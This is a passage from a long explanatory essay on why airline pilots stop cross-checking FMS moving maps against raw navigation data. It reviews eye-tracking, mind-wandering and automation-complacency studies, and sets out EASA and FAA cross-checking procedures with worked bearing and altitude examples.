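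Before the final descent, the successful pilots spent 25 percent of their time looking at the altimeter and vertical speed indicator and less than 1 percent looking outside, compared with 18 percent and 4 percent for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in time spent on the instrument that shows localizer deviation. During the final descent, they did not differ significantly on any instrument. But with groups of 22 and 14, such a test has only about an even chance of detecting a fairly large true difference of 0.7 standard deviations.

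The order in which pilots looked at the instruments seemed to distinguish the groups better. Before the final descent, the successful pilots' most common sequence was from the attitude indicator to the altimeter and back. It made up 4.3 percent of their sequences, compared with 2.0 percent for the unsuccessful pilots. Fu and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory and do not claim that they caused the better flying. The successful pilots averaged 1,896 flight hours and the unsuccessful pilots 440, so experience could explain both the scan and the better flying. Bad flying can also change the scan, since a pilot who has drifted off the localizer has good reason to keep looking at it.

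The instruments showed no false information, and the pilots had no flight director to follow. The experiment is therefore some evidence of how pilots use raw data when they have to, but it can't show whether they would check the same readings while an autopilot flew a route shown on a map.

### Why looking does not prove understanding

Pilots can look directly at a wrong indication without noticing that it is wrong. Sarter describes a simulator study of 20 airline pilots in which the main flight display showed, on three occasions, a mode label that made no sense at that stage of the flight. Each time, between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the label, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that it was inappropriate.

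In one scenario flown by the NASA crews, the autothrottle, which had been holding the aircraft's speed, disconnected without its usual warning tone. On the worst flight, the aircraft lost 84 knots in almost two minutes, while the two pilots looked at the airspeed indicator 16 times between them, for more than a second each time. Dill and colleagues conclude that looking more often did not necessarily help crews recognize the problem sooner. But their figures for the five flights with this fault in a holding pattern suggest some connection. The crew that recognized it soonest looked every 4.4 seconds, and the two slowest looked every 7.4 and 9.8 seconds. This pattern may be misleading, because a crew that notices the airspeed falling will naturally keep looking at it, which raises the average rate when the episode is short.

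A pilot can also take in a reading without looking directly at it. The airline pilots tested by Lounis and colleagues held their speed more accurately than the non-pilots, yet the speed scale rarely appeared in their most common gaze sequences. They may have seen it moving at the edge of their vision.

Eye-tracking equipment also adds uncertainty. The tracker in the Cessna experiment was accurate to between 0.5 and 1.0 degrees, an error of up to 1.1 centimetres at the pilots' distance from the screen. Because the whole cockpit was shown on a 24-inch monitor, the tracker may have been too imprecise to distinguish a look at a deviation pointer from a look at a number beside it.

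Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, recommend combining gaze records with pilots' reports or control inputs. They also note that pilots generally look at an instrument with a strong expectation of what it will show. This matters for raw data because a glance at a DME reading of 19.2 miles checks the map only if the pilot has some idea of what the distance should be. The gaze record is the same whether or not the pilot has that idea.

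Sarter concludes that pilots prefer to monitor raw data rather than mode labels, but uses "raw data" to mean indications of the aircraft's behaviour, such as airspeed, altitude and attitude. This preference is therefore not evidence that pilots check the map against a radio beacon.

### Thought probes

A pilot can look at an instrument while thinking about something else, as Casner and Schooler have shown in studies of mind-wandering. Thought probes are meant to detect this. At unpredictable moments, the experimenter asks what the pilot was just thinking about and records whether it was the flight or something else.

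Probes that ask pilots whether they are thinking about the flight rely on pilots' willingness to admit to daydreaming. Each probe may also bring a wandering mind back to the flight, so frequent probes can disturb what they measure, while infrequent ones give imprecise results. If a pilot's thoughts are elsewhere on 3 probes out of 10, the true share of time spent daydreaming could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. A pilot absorbed in reprogramming the FMS would also report thinking about the flight at every probe, even without checking raw data.

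### Watching normal flights

An observer in a spare cockpit seat can record whether the crew tune a beacon by hand, call out its distance or compare it with the map. These observations can show how common such habits are in everyday flying, which simulator experiments cannot. But the observer cannot record checks that pilots make silently, and pilots may follow procedures more carefully when someone is watching.

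Real position errors are too rare for an observer to see how crews deal with them. Even at the Addis Ababa aircraft's rate, an airline would have to observe about 2,500 flights to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Observation is therefore better for counting checks than for measuring whether they work.

### Problems common to simulator tests

Airlines use simulators largely to rehearse failures, so pilots who enter one expect something to go wrong. Some experiments strengthen that expectation. In a study by van de Merwe and colleagues that Sarter describes, researchers told 12 A320 pilots during a pause that a malfunction was coming. The pilots then looked less at the map and main flight display and more at the aircraft systems display. Even without a warning, the first planted fault makes a crew watch for the next. The NASA crews flew about 20 flights each over two days, and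 the Florida students in the spoofing experiment met three false-data scenarios in a row.

This makes it hard to both surprise a crew and measure its awareness precisely. A crew can be truly surprised perhaps once, but one run is far too little data to calculate a d′ for that crew. A researcher can instead test many crews once each and calculate a single d′ for the whole group, but the result shows little about any one crew.

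Repeated tests of a few pilots cannot replace a larger sample. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, 19 pilots each completed 15 monitoring challenges in a Boeing 737 simulator, for a total of 285 results. But a pilot who misses one challenge is more likely to miss another. If the correlation between the same pilot's results were 0.2, an assumed figure, the 285 results would provide only about as much information as 75 results from separate pilots.

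Volunteers may also differ from other pilots in ways that affect the result. The four who accepted Smith's invitation averaged 16,000 flight hours, and three had been airline instructors. Pilots who doubt their raw-data skills might well avoid such a study, which would make the published results too favourable. Recruiting more volunteers would make the results more precise but would not remove this bias.

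### What a direct test would need

A direct test would introduce an error visible only in the raw data. The experimenter could move the FMS position two miles to one side and feed this false position to the map, flight director and autopilot, while a VOR that the FMS is not using still gives the correct bearing. With the beacon 19 miles ahead, the bearing would differ from the map by about 6 degrees. At 60 miles the difference would be about 2 degrees, which a pilot could reasonably attribute to ordinary beacon error, so the experimenter would have to choose the distance carefully.

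A test would have to give the crew no alert, no hint from the controller and no view of the ground, since any of these might reveal the error without the raw data. Van Dijk's airspeed fault comes fairly close because comparing two readings could expose it, but neither reading was a computed position.

Runs with no faults would show how often crews wrongly suspect the map. Other runs should have a correct map and a faulty beacon, so that crews cannot score well by always believing the needle. On these runs, crews should notice that the map and needle disagree and look for a third source.

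The researcher would also have to record the reason for each response. As soon as a crew questioned the position or changed course, the researcher would ask which reading had prompted them. A crew that broke off an approach because the wind arrow looked odd would have acted sensibly without showing raw-data awareness. If the crew did not respond, the researcher could stop the simulator and ask each pilot separately what the bearing had been and whether it agreed with the map. Together with a gaze recording, the answers would help separate pilots who never looked at the bearing from those who looked but did not compare it with the map, and from those who noticed the discrepancy but said nothing.

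With one surprise per crew, a study would need about 96 crews, or 192 pilots, to estimate a detection rate near 50 percent to within ten percentage points. At the response rate in Smith's study, researchers would have to invite 24,000 pilots to recruit that many. They would probably do better to persuade an airline to build the test into the simulator sessions that all its pilots must attend, which would also remove most of the volunteer bias.

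## Why pilots stop checking the underlying data

Research on attention helps explain why a pilot would stop checking the map against a beacon's raw bearing. The check takes effort and nearly always confirms what the map shows. Most of this research used other instruments and other kinds of automation, so applying it to raw bearings requires some inference.

### How expectations direct the glance

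*Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020), a NASA report for the FAA, describes monitoring as a cycle centred on the situation model, the pilot's mental picture of the flight at that moment. Pilots build it from incoming information, past experience and general knowledge, such as how quickly an airliner slows down in a descent.

The cycle starts when a pilot notices a gap or inconsistency in their mental picture. The pilot uses that picture to judge which reading would resolve the problem, where to find it and roughly what it should be. A reading close to the expected value confirms the picture, but a very different one surprises the pilot, who has to look for an explanation and change the picture.

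A pilot navigating by raw data goes through this cycle constantly. In the earlier VOR example, the beacon was 19.2 miles away and 12° to the right. A minute later the aircraft has moved four miles, so the pilot no longer knows exactly where it is. The pilot expects the beacon to be about 15 miles away and 15° to the right, and checks the instruments. If the bearing is still 12°, the reading, the heading or the pilot's estimate of the position is wrong.

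A moving map shows the pilot where the aircraft is at a glance, before the pilot notices any uncertainty about its position. The pilot then uses the map both to predict where the aircraft will be next and to check that prediction. If the map has shifted, the prediction and the check rely on the same wrong position estimate, so each glance seems to confirm that the map is right. The raw bearing would contradict the map, but the pilot has no reason to look at it.

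Mumaw and colleagues regard the navigation display as an improvement because it integrates more information than single instruments do. They also argue that skilled pilots keep a picture of the flight that is separate from the displays. To study this, they interviewed ten highly experienced airline pilots about difficult situations. In one, a controller keeps an aircraft at 31,000 feet past the FMS's planned descent point, and the aircraft must still cross a later waypoint at or below 16,000 feet. The pilots use a rule of thumb of three miles for every thousand feet to work out that they must start the 15,000-foot descent no later than 45 miles before the waypoint.

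The pilot calculates the 45 miles independently, as instructors want, but watches for that point on the navigation display. An error in the position estimate therefore also shifts the start of the descent. Even the monitoring that experts describe can depend entirely on the position estimate.

Expectations can also mislead pilots who do check the data. Mumaw and colleagues cite the crew of Spanair flight 5022, who ran the correct checklist before take-off but did not notice that the flaps were in the wrong position. The captain at Resolute Bay likewise accepted what the localizer pointer showed but did not revise his understanding of the situation.

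The NASA model draws on earlier research and on interviews, which were not an experimental test of it. It plausibly explains why a map would reduce raw-data checks, but it cannot show how large the reduction is.

### What draws a pilot's attention

The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed a model that predicts where people look from four factors. Salience is how much an indication stands out. Effort is the work needed to shift attention to it. Expectancy is how often it changes, and value is how much it matters to the task. The initials give the model its name, SEEV. In its common additive form, it is

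$$P(A) = s\,S - ef\,EF + ex\,EX + v\,V$$

P(A) is the likelihood of looking at area A. The other capital letters are scores for the four factors, and the small letters are the weights a researcher gives them. Effort has a minus sign because it discourages looking.

The table applies the formula to a raw bearing, with every weight set to 1 and invented scores from 0 to 3. The totals rank the readings but are not percentages.

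| Reading | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft symbol on the map | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Raw bearing beside the map | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Raw bearing on another display page | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose an instructor convinces the pilot that the bearing is as important as the map. The bearing's value rises to 3, but its total rises only to 1 if it is on another page. Moving the bearing next to the map raises its total to 4 without changing the pilot's opinion of it. Different scores would change the size of this gap.

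The bearing has a low expectancy score because it changes slowly, by about 3° in a minute in the VOR example and by much less when the beacon is far ahead. Altitude, by comparison, changes by 25 feet every second in a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot needs to know whether the bearing differs from the map, and that difference may stay close to zero for years.

Mumaw and colleagues accept that the SEEV model (salience, effort, expectancy and value) predicts eye movements fairly accurately, but doubt that it explains much about airline monitoring. Few indications on a modern flight deck flash or change colour, so salience varies little. The fastest-changing indications are mostly right in front of the pilot, so effort and expectancy are hard to separate. They consider value the most important factor and the only one that training can address, but the model does not explain how a pilot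 determines it.

A raw-data bearing is useful mainly when the map might be wrong, so a pilot who has never seen a wrong map will probably see little value in checking it.

### A check that almost never finds anything

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous map error occurs on one approach in 20,000. A pilot who flies 300 approaches a year for 35 years would have about a 41 percent chance of encountering at least one, so most pilots would retire without seeing any. An airline that flies 200,000 approaches a year would have about ten each year.

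Real rates vary widely. At the Addis Ababa aircraft's rate, the same pilot would encounter a large position error once every 2.8 years, though not all such errors are dangerous and most modern airliners have GPS. False positions may be common near a spoofing transmitter.

Suppose the check makes a difference on one approach in 20,000. A pilot who skips it gets the same result on the other 19,999. Burian (2016), in *Flight Path Monitoring*, a NASA workshop presentation, lists this lack of feedback among the barriers to good monitoring. Pilots can see the needles move when they fly badly by hand, but they usually get no such signal when they monitor badly.

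Burian also cites observations of more than 14,000 flights at a major US airline. Flights with poor or marginal monitoring had two to three times as many mismanaged errors as flights with outstanding monitoring. This suggests that weak monitoring does harm that pilots don't notice. But an observer who has just seen a crew mishandle an error may rate its monitoring lower as a result, which would exaggerate the link.

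### Experiments with reliable automation

The best-known experiment on this subject compared automation of constant reliability with automation of variable reliability. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments, using a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main task, each person steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The person was supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

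Each participant completed four 30-minute sessions. For some, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes of automation, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference, so boredom alone can't explain the result. People seem to have shifted their attention away from the automated task because they had two others to do. Similarly, an airline crew in a busy descent has to attend to the radio, the checklist and the next altitude limit, while the map seems to need no attention.

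The participants met failures within a few hours, but a pilot may wait decades for one, which limits the comparison with flying. The difference probably makes the problem worse in airline service, but the experiment did not test that. More experience may not help. In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. That makes sense if most practice consists of flights on which the automation works.

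Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied a related problem they called automation bias, in which people use an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. It produces omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, a pilot may not notice a map shift because no message appears. It also produces commission errors, in which people follow wrong automated advice despite contrary evidence, as when a pilot sees that the VOR disagrees with the map but follows the wrong map anyway.

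In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always correct. Half also had a computer aid, usually right, that pointed out events and recommended actions. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it on the same events. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65 percent of the time.

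The correct gauges were on the screen throughout, so the students' errors did not come from missing information. The experiment is the closest laboratory parallel to a pilot with a shifted map and a good VOR bearing. But the students knew they could trust the gauges. A pilot whose map and VOR needle disagree can't be sure which is right, and at Addis Ababa the needle was wrong.

Airline pilots made similar errors in an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation bias* (1998). When a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire, pilots shut the engine down although the other engine readings were normal. Many later remembered other signs of a fire that had never appeared. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been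 more careful pilots already.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and found that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second pilot is therefore not a complete safeguard, particularly if both pilots look at the same display.

### Where airline pilots look

Gaze studies show what pilots stop looking at when they have too much to watch. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), who found that only one of 20 pilots noticed a planted mode label, also measured how the pilots divided their attention during an ordinary hour of flying. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the study's design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with realistic checklists and air traffic control instructions. The flight included a runway change, a diversion from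 the programmed route and, near the end, the loss of the glide slope indication.

The pilots spent only 2.5 percent of their scan on the mode labels, according to Sarter. Their glances at the labels averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for other parts of the same display. It makes sense that they preferred airspeed, altitude and attitude, because these readings show what the aircraft is actually doing.

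The planted labels did not affect the aircraft's behaviour, so pilots could not detect them from the readings they preferred. A map shift can be just as hard to notice, because the aircraft still flies level and steady at the right speed, but in the wrong place. Although the experiment did not include a map shift, it shows how pilots using a scan that works well for basic flying can miss other kinds of error.

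Flying by hand does not necessarily bring attention back to raw data either. Sarter describes a 1978 study by Spady in which seven airline pilots flew ILS approaches in a Boeing 737 simulator with older instruments. The flight director accounted for 52 percent of their looking when the autopilot was flying and 73 percent when they flew by hand, and the average look increased from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds. Some of the 73 percent may have been spent looking at raw deviations on the edge of the same instrument, which the figures do not separate.

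Two pilots could catch what the other misses by looking at different things. In a study by Björklund and colleagues, also in Sarter's review, crews in a 737 simulator experienced 418 mode changes. The flying pilot looked at the mode label after 56 percent of them, and the other pilot after 65 percent. If their lapses were independent, both would miss about 15 percent of the changes (0.44 × 0.35). If their lapses overlapped as much as possible, both would miss 35 percent.

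The two pilots' lapses in monitoring probably coincide to some extent. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews. As the flying pilots looked less at the main flight instrument, their average time on the main navigation instrument rose from 18 to 52.5 seconds. The monitoring pilots made the same shift, with their time on the navigation instrument rising from 36.4 to 50.5 seconds and their time on the main flight instrument falling from 58.5 to 39.8 seconds.

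Jarvis concludes that the second pilot may duplicate the first pilot's monitoring weaknesses. Two pilots who both study the map have made at most one check of the position estimate, so the second may miss the same map error as the first.

### Where their thoughts go

Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, used thought probes to study when pilots' minds wander. They had 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots fly an arrival into New York's JFK airport in a simulator. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked which of three things they were thinking about: the task at hand, something broader about the flight (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated. Each pilot answered eight times, giving 144 answers.

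The pilots chose how much automation to use. At the higher level, the FMS planned and flew the descent. At the lower level, the pilots decided when to descend and set each altitude and speed themselves, while the FMS still steered between waypoints.

| Automation level | Task at hand | Broader flight-related thought | Unrelated thought | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 50% | 29% | 21% | 24 |
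| Higher | 27% | 56% | 18% | 120 |

At the higher level of automation, pilots thought less about immediate tasks and more about the flight as a whole, as its designers had promised. They did not daydream more. But planning ahead can also take a pilot's mind off the readings. Casner and Schooler's examples of immediate tasks were following the localizer and glide slope needles and typing into the FMS, so the figures don't show how much of the decline in such thoughts concerned raw data.

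Unrelated thoughts depended more on how well the flight was going. They made up 21 percent of answers when pilots were meeting the altitude and speed limits, and 7 percent when they were missing them. They were most common, at 25 percent, when neither pilot was operating the automation. A shifted map would put pilots in the condition where unrelated thoughts were more common, because the displays show a flight that is going well.

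The 7 percent figure is imprecise. Pilots reported 26 unrelated thoughts in all, so the figure must represent about two of roughly 30 answers. Pilots also chose their own level of automation and may have picked the higher level when the flight was already easy.

A second study, *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015), found that monitoring could fail through distraction, daydreaming and even diligence. According to UC Santa Barbara, Schooler's university, pilots were thinking about unrelated matters up to half the time and missed a quarter of the events they were supposed to monitor. Other cockpit tasks kept them alert but also caused them to miss events, so an airline cannot solve the problem just by giving pilots more to do.

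Mumaw and colleagues cite research in which performance on a monitoring task declined within 15 minutes, even without interruptions, and conclude that urging pilots to stay vigilant will not work. Sharpe (2025) goes further in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, arguing that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for people, but that stronger claim isn't needed here.

### The dispute over "complacency"

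Parasuraman and colleagues put the word "complacency" in quotation marks in the title of their 1993 paper, and researchers have argued about the term ever since. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), called it a label without a mechanism. When an investigator says a crew missed an error because they were complacent, the only evidence of complacency is the missed error. This reasoning is circular, so it could explain any accident and could never be proved wrong.

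The criticism may apply to accident statistics such as the PARC/CAST working group's figure for overconfidence in automation. If reviewers inferred overconfidence because pilots had not intervened, the figure describes what happened without explaining it.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a different objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000). A person who has many things to watch should look only occasionally at one that is almost always right. Even someone with the best possible schedule will miss some failures that happen between looks, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove complacency, a researcher must show that the person looked less often than was optimal.

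The best amount of checking is hard to determine. Suppose one approach in 20,000 has a dangerous map error, and pilots make three five-second checks on every approach. That is about 83 hours of checking for each dangerous error, which is little time if it catches the error. But during a busy approach, the checks take time away from watching the speed, the height or other traffic. If they catch 80 percent of dangerous map errors, they prevent one in every 25,000 approaches. If looking away causes an equally dangerous mistake more often than that, the checks do more harm than good.

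In quiet cruise, a pilot can look away from other tasks with very little risk, so the case for skipping the check is weak. It is also weak where spoofing is common. If one approach in 100 had a dangerous false position, the checks would be worthwhile unless they caused an equally dangerous mistake more than once in 125 approaches. Moray and Inagaki's argument therefore does not justify a low rate of checking everywhere, because an optimal pilot would check much more often in some situations than in others.

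Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in *Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation* (2008), arguing that researchers can measure these concepts separately from performance and use them to make testable predictions. Parasuraman and Manzey then proposed a more specific mechanism, in which complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people divide their attention.

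Laboratory researchers can study complacency without inferring it from a single missed failure. In the 1993 experiment, the researchers set the number of tasks and the pattern of the automation's reliability in advance, and these conditions affected how many failures people caught. Complacency is harder for accident investigators to establish, because they usually have no record of where the pilots were looking and cannot rerun the flight with less reliable automation.

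Answering Moray and Inagaki's objection requires a standard for how much checking is enough. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried to provide one in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They had 24 people supervise a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and recorded which readings each person consulted before accepting a diagnosis. People often consulted fewer readings than they needed to verify the diagnosis, and those who accepted a wrong one tended to have checked least. Prior experience of the aid's failures increased checking, so training may reduce the problem even if it cannot prevent it. But a complete check is not always optimal, since people with other urgent tasks may be right to skip some readings.

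A complete check of the map is fairly easy to define, because it requires a reading from a source that did not contribute to the position estimate. How often to check is harder for a pilot to judge. A pilot who has flown for 20 years without a map error has good reason, from personal experience, to check rarely, and the map does not show when the risk has risen. An airline that has ten such errors a year, or that received interference reports from the same route the day before, has evidence for checking more often, but its pilots will not have that evidence unless the airline shares it.

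## Cross-checking procedures and their limits

Pilots cannot easily judge from experience how often to check the map, so regulators and airlines schedule the checks at particular points in the flight. A check can catch an error only if it includes a reading that the error has not affected.

### What the crew do

The first check compares the FMS route with the chart and needs no radio aid. Under the airline guidance in EASA's *Annex to Decision 2016/015/R* (2016), crews confirm before departure that the navigation database is current, then compare the runway, the waypoint order, and each leg's track and length with the chart. At the start of the take-off roll, they check that the map shows the aircraft on the runway. Before starting an approach, they compare the loaded procedure with the chart again, including the inbound course and descent angle. The 2025 text of the UK CAA's *AMC2 NCC.OP.116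 Performance-based navigation*, which covers non-commercial flights in complex aircraft, contains the same checks.

Checking a leg's track and distance matters because a mistyped entry can select a valid waypoint far from the intended route. At Cali, the approach led south along the valley, but the leg to Romeo ran about 132 miles east-northeast. Either the track or the distance would have revealed the error if the second pilot had checked it before the first executed the change.

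Next, the pilots tune a ground station by hand and identify it. According to the FAA, only a VOR's Morse code or recorded voice identification proves which station they are receiving. A live voice on the frequency is not enough, because the same office may broadcast through several stations.

The pilots then compare the station's raw bearing and distance with its position on the map. The FAA's *Section 2. Performance-Based Navigation (PBN) and Area Navigation (RNAV)* recommends routine checks like this because they could help reveal a false GPS position.

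Crews next check their height. EASA tells them to set their altimeters to the current local pressure and confirm that the two readings agree to within 100 feet by the final approach fix, where the last part of the approach begins. On the way down, pilots also compare altitude with distance from the runway, which the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) recommends especially at night or in cloud. A working group from airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and US government agencies wrote the guide.

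If two readings disagree, the crew first make sure the aircraft is safely above the ground. The guide advises pilots who become confused at low altitude to climb, and either pilot to call for a go-around at the first sign of confusion. The crew then tell the controller and look for a third reading, because they cannot tell from two conflicting readings which one is wrong, as the VOR was at Addis Ababa.

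A controller with radar is often the quickest third source for a cross-check. The working group analysed 188 reports of monitoring errors from one US airline. The monitoring pilot eventually caught the error in a third of the incidents, and air traffic control in another third.

Under EASA's conditions, a crew that cannot see well enough to land should abandon a satellite-based approach if the navigation system signals a failure, the aircraft strays too far from the computed path, or the crew loses the on-board monitoring. None of these conditions applies when the FMS accepts a false position two miles to one side. An airline that wants its crews to act on a conflicting raw bearing must therefore say so in its own procedures and specify how large a conflict requires action.

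### Checking the bearing

Suppose an aircraft is flying north and the map shows a VOR directly ahead, 20 nautical miles away. The pilot tunes the station by hand and reads a bearing of 006° instead of 360°. If the raw bearing is right, the aircraft is west of its position on the map by

$$20 \times \sin 6^\circ \approx 2.1 \text{ nautical miles}$$

The rule of thumb gives 6 × 20 / 60, or 2.0 miles, which is close enough. The usual limit on position uncertainty near an airport is 1 mile, so the crew should not continue on the map alone.

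The distance reading would barely reveal this error. If the aircraft were 2.1 miles to one side of its place on the map, the DME would read √(20² + 2.1²), or 20.1 miles, instead of 20. An error of 2.1 miles along the track would change the distance by 2.1 miles but leave the bearing unchanged, so the pilot needs both readings.

Small disagreements are harder to interpret. Pilots who accept 2° as ordinary beacon error can miss a sideways error of 0.7 miles when they are 20 miles from the station, and 2.1 miles when they are 60 miles from it. A nearby station gives a finer check, but only if the pilot allows for height. If an aircraft is 30,000 feet above a station and 10.0 miles from it on the map, the DME should read 11.2 miles, and a pilot expecting 10.0 would wrongly suspect the map.

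Comparing the FMS map with a VOR needle won't reveal a VOR error if the FMS computed the map from the same VOR, as at Addis Ababa, because the map then has the same error. GPS, a second VOR or the controller's radar would expose it. If the GPS position is false instead, the first VOR is a good check, as long as the FMS is not using it.

Pilots have to know which sensors the FMS is using. EASA tells crews to confirm before the flight whether the FMS should exclude any ground aids, and to verify before a satellite-based approach that it is using the satellite receiver. Those steps also help the crew choose a station to use as an independent check.

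### Checking the height

A three-degree path falls about 318 feet per nautical mile, so five miles from the runway threshold an aircraft on it should be

$$5 \times 318 = 1{,}590 \text{ feet}$$

above the threshold. If the threshold is 700 feet above sea level, the altimeter should read about 2,290 feet. The charted figure may be some 50 feet higher, because approach paths usually cross the threshold at about that height.

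The pilot has to know where the distance is measured from. A DME station may be some way from the threshold, and a one-mile error moves the target height by 318 feet. Some pilots use GPS distance instead of DME. The FAA's *ENR 1.17 Performance-Based Navigation (PBN) and Area Navigation (RNAV)* tells them to select the waypoint for the DME station, because distances from a satellite-based procedure may not match the DME distances.

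A wrong altimeter setting defeats a check of height against distance. If both pilots set a QNH that is 10 hectopascals too high, as happened near Paris in 2022 after a controller gave a crew the wrong value, the altimeters show the expected height five miles out, but the aircraft is only about 1,310 feet above the threshold. The crew also pass EASA's 100-foot comparison between the altimeters, because both have the same error. If only one pilot makes a setting error, the comparison detects it only when it exceeds about 3.7 hectopascals.

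Cold air causes a similar error even when the QNH is right. An altimeter assumes a standard temperature, but two pressure levels are closer together in cold air. In air 20°C colder than standard, an aircraft whose altimeter shows 1,590 feet above the airport is really at about 1,480 feet (1,590 × 267/287, using absolute temperatures). EASA tells crews not to start an approach that uses barometric vertical guidance if the temperature is outside the published limits, unless the system has approved compensation.

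An ILS glide slope, which does not depend on air pressure, would expose either error. A radio altimeter would show 1,310 feet in the Paris-type example if the ground below was level with the runway. Its reading is harder to compare over hills. Without an ILS, the simplest defence against a wrong QNH is to get the value again from a different source, such as the airport's recorded broadcast if the controller supplied the first one.

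| Error | Check that still passes | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty VOR that also feeds the map | Bearing from that VOR against the map | GPS, another VOR or radar |
| False GPS position | GPS against the map | Hand-tuned VOR and DME that the FMS is not using |
| Same wrong QNH on both altimeters | Altitude against distance | ILS glide slope or a second pressure report |
| Wrong waypoint in the route | Bearing and distance against the map | Chart and the controller's clearance |

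### Where the rules require raw data

Under the FAA's ENR 1.17, pilots may not fly a localizer course on FMS guidance without reference to raw localizer data. On a final approach based on a VOR or a non-directional beacon, they may use FMS guidance, but the station must be working and they must monitor it to confirm that they are aligned with the final course. Elsewhere, unless the aircraft's flight manual requires them to monitor the ground aids, pilots may generally fly between VORs on FMS guidance without monitoring the stations, or use the FMS in place of a station that is out of service.

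The FMS maker Honeywell (2021) gives the same advice on monitoring during final approach. It adds that flight manuals often prohibit flying a localizer approach on FMS guidance because an ILS requires much greater lateral accuracy near the runway. The American rule for VOR approaches is stricter than the Airbus presentation described earlier, which does not require pilots to monitor raw data while GPS is the primary source.

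Satellite-based approaches have no ground beam or beacon to monitor, so EASA instead limits how far the aircraft may stray from the computed path. If it sinks more than 75 feet below that path, the crew must abandon the approach unless they have the visual references to continue. On a descent of 318 feet per mile, an error of a quarter of a mile in the computed position along the track would put the aircraft about 80 feet too low, but the displayed deviation would still be zero.

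Some pilots find the raw-data rules out of date. According to an article in *Flying*, the rules have questionable safety benefits and force pilots into awkward workarounds even though GPS is more precise. The advisory circular behind the rules, the FAA's *Use of suitable Area navigation (RNAV) system on Conventional Routes and Procedures* (2011), is still active.

Cross-checking GPS guidance against raw data is harder in cockpits that cannot easily show the localizer beside it, and a VOR can be less accurate than the GPS position it is supposed to check. But a precise GPS receiver can still report a false position. The localizer is worth monitoring because its errors have different causes from those of GPS.

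The same reasoning supports keeping a ground-based alternative available. EASA allows a crew to plan on an alternate airport only if that airport or the destination has an approach that does not rely on satellites. The United States keeps a reduced network of VORs, described in the FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, so that an airport with an ILS or VOR approach is always within 100 nautical miles in the contiguous states, or 25 minutes' flying at 240 knots. The network gives an aircraft somewhere to land, but it may not provide a precise check of the map en route, since a 2° error at 100 miles amounts to 3.5 miles.

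### What British Airways and the Flight Safety Foundation recommend

British Airways based its advice on the fleet comparison described earlier. According to Learmount, the airline suggested that pilots tune a beacon by hand on each departure and arrival, and keep a chart open throughout the flight to see the context of what the map showed. Because the map showed only two dimensions, they would also relate the aircraft's actual and required altitudes to it. The airline also suggested that, when workload allowed, pilots do more tasks by hand or announce autopilot mode changes.

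Checking against a beacon is the only one of these habits that directly tests the position estimate. Keeping the chart open helps pilots catch route errors, and the altitude habit adds the missing vertical dimension. Announcing modes keeps pilots talking and lets them compare their understanding of the flight, but it does not reveal a map shift. Learmount describes the evidence that led to these recommendations but does not report any later comparison of crews who did and did not follow them.

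The Flight Safety Foundation's guide makes 20 recommendations on monitoring practice, company procedures, automation and training. It defines cross-checking as comparing "separate, independent sources of information", and advises pilots to consider that the main flight display and the map might be "lying". By this definition, a pilot who compares the map with the flight director has not cross-checked the position, because the two are not independent sources.

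Much of the guide concerns when pilots should look at the flight instruments. It divides the flight by how likely or how serious a departure from the intended path would be. It rates vulnerability as low in level cruise above 10,000 feet, medium in most climbs and descents, and high on final approach, in turns and in the last 1,000 feet before levelling off. It advises pilots to look at the instruments more often as vulnerability rises, and to finish other tasks beforehand. It suggests looking often enough to notice a deviation before it becomes unmanageable, but gives no number of looks per minute.

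This scheme works better for an aircraft that is leaving its computed path than for one whose position estimate is wrong, because a false position can appear in level cruise. However, the crew have time during cruise to find the error. They can compare the route with the chart, choose a suitable beacon and check the map before the descent begins.

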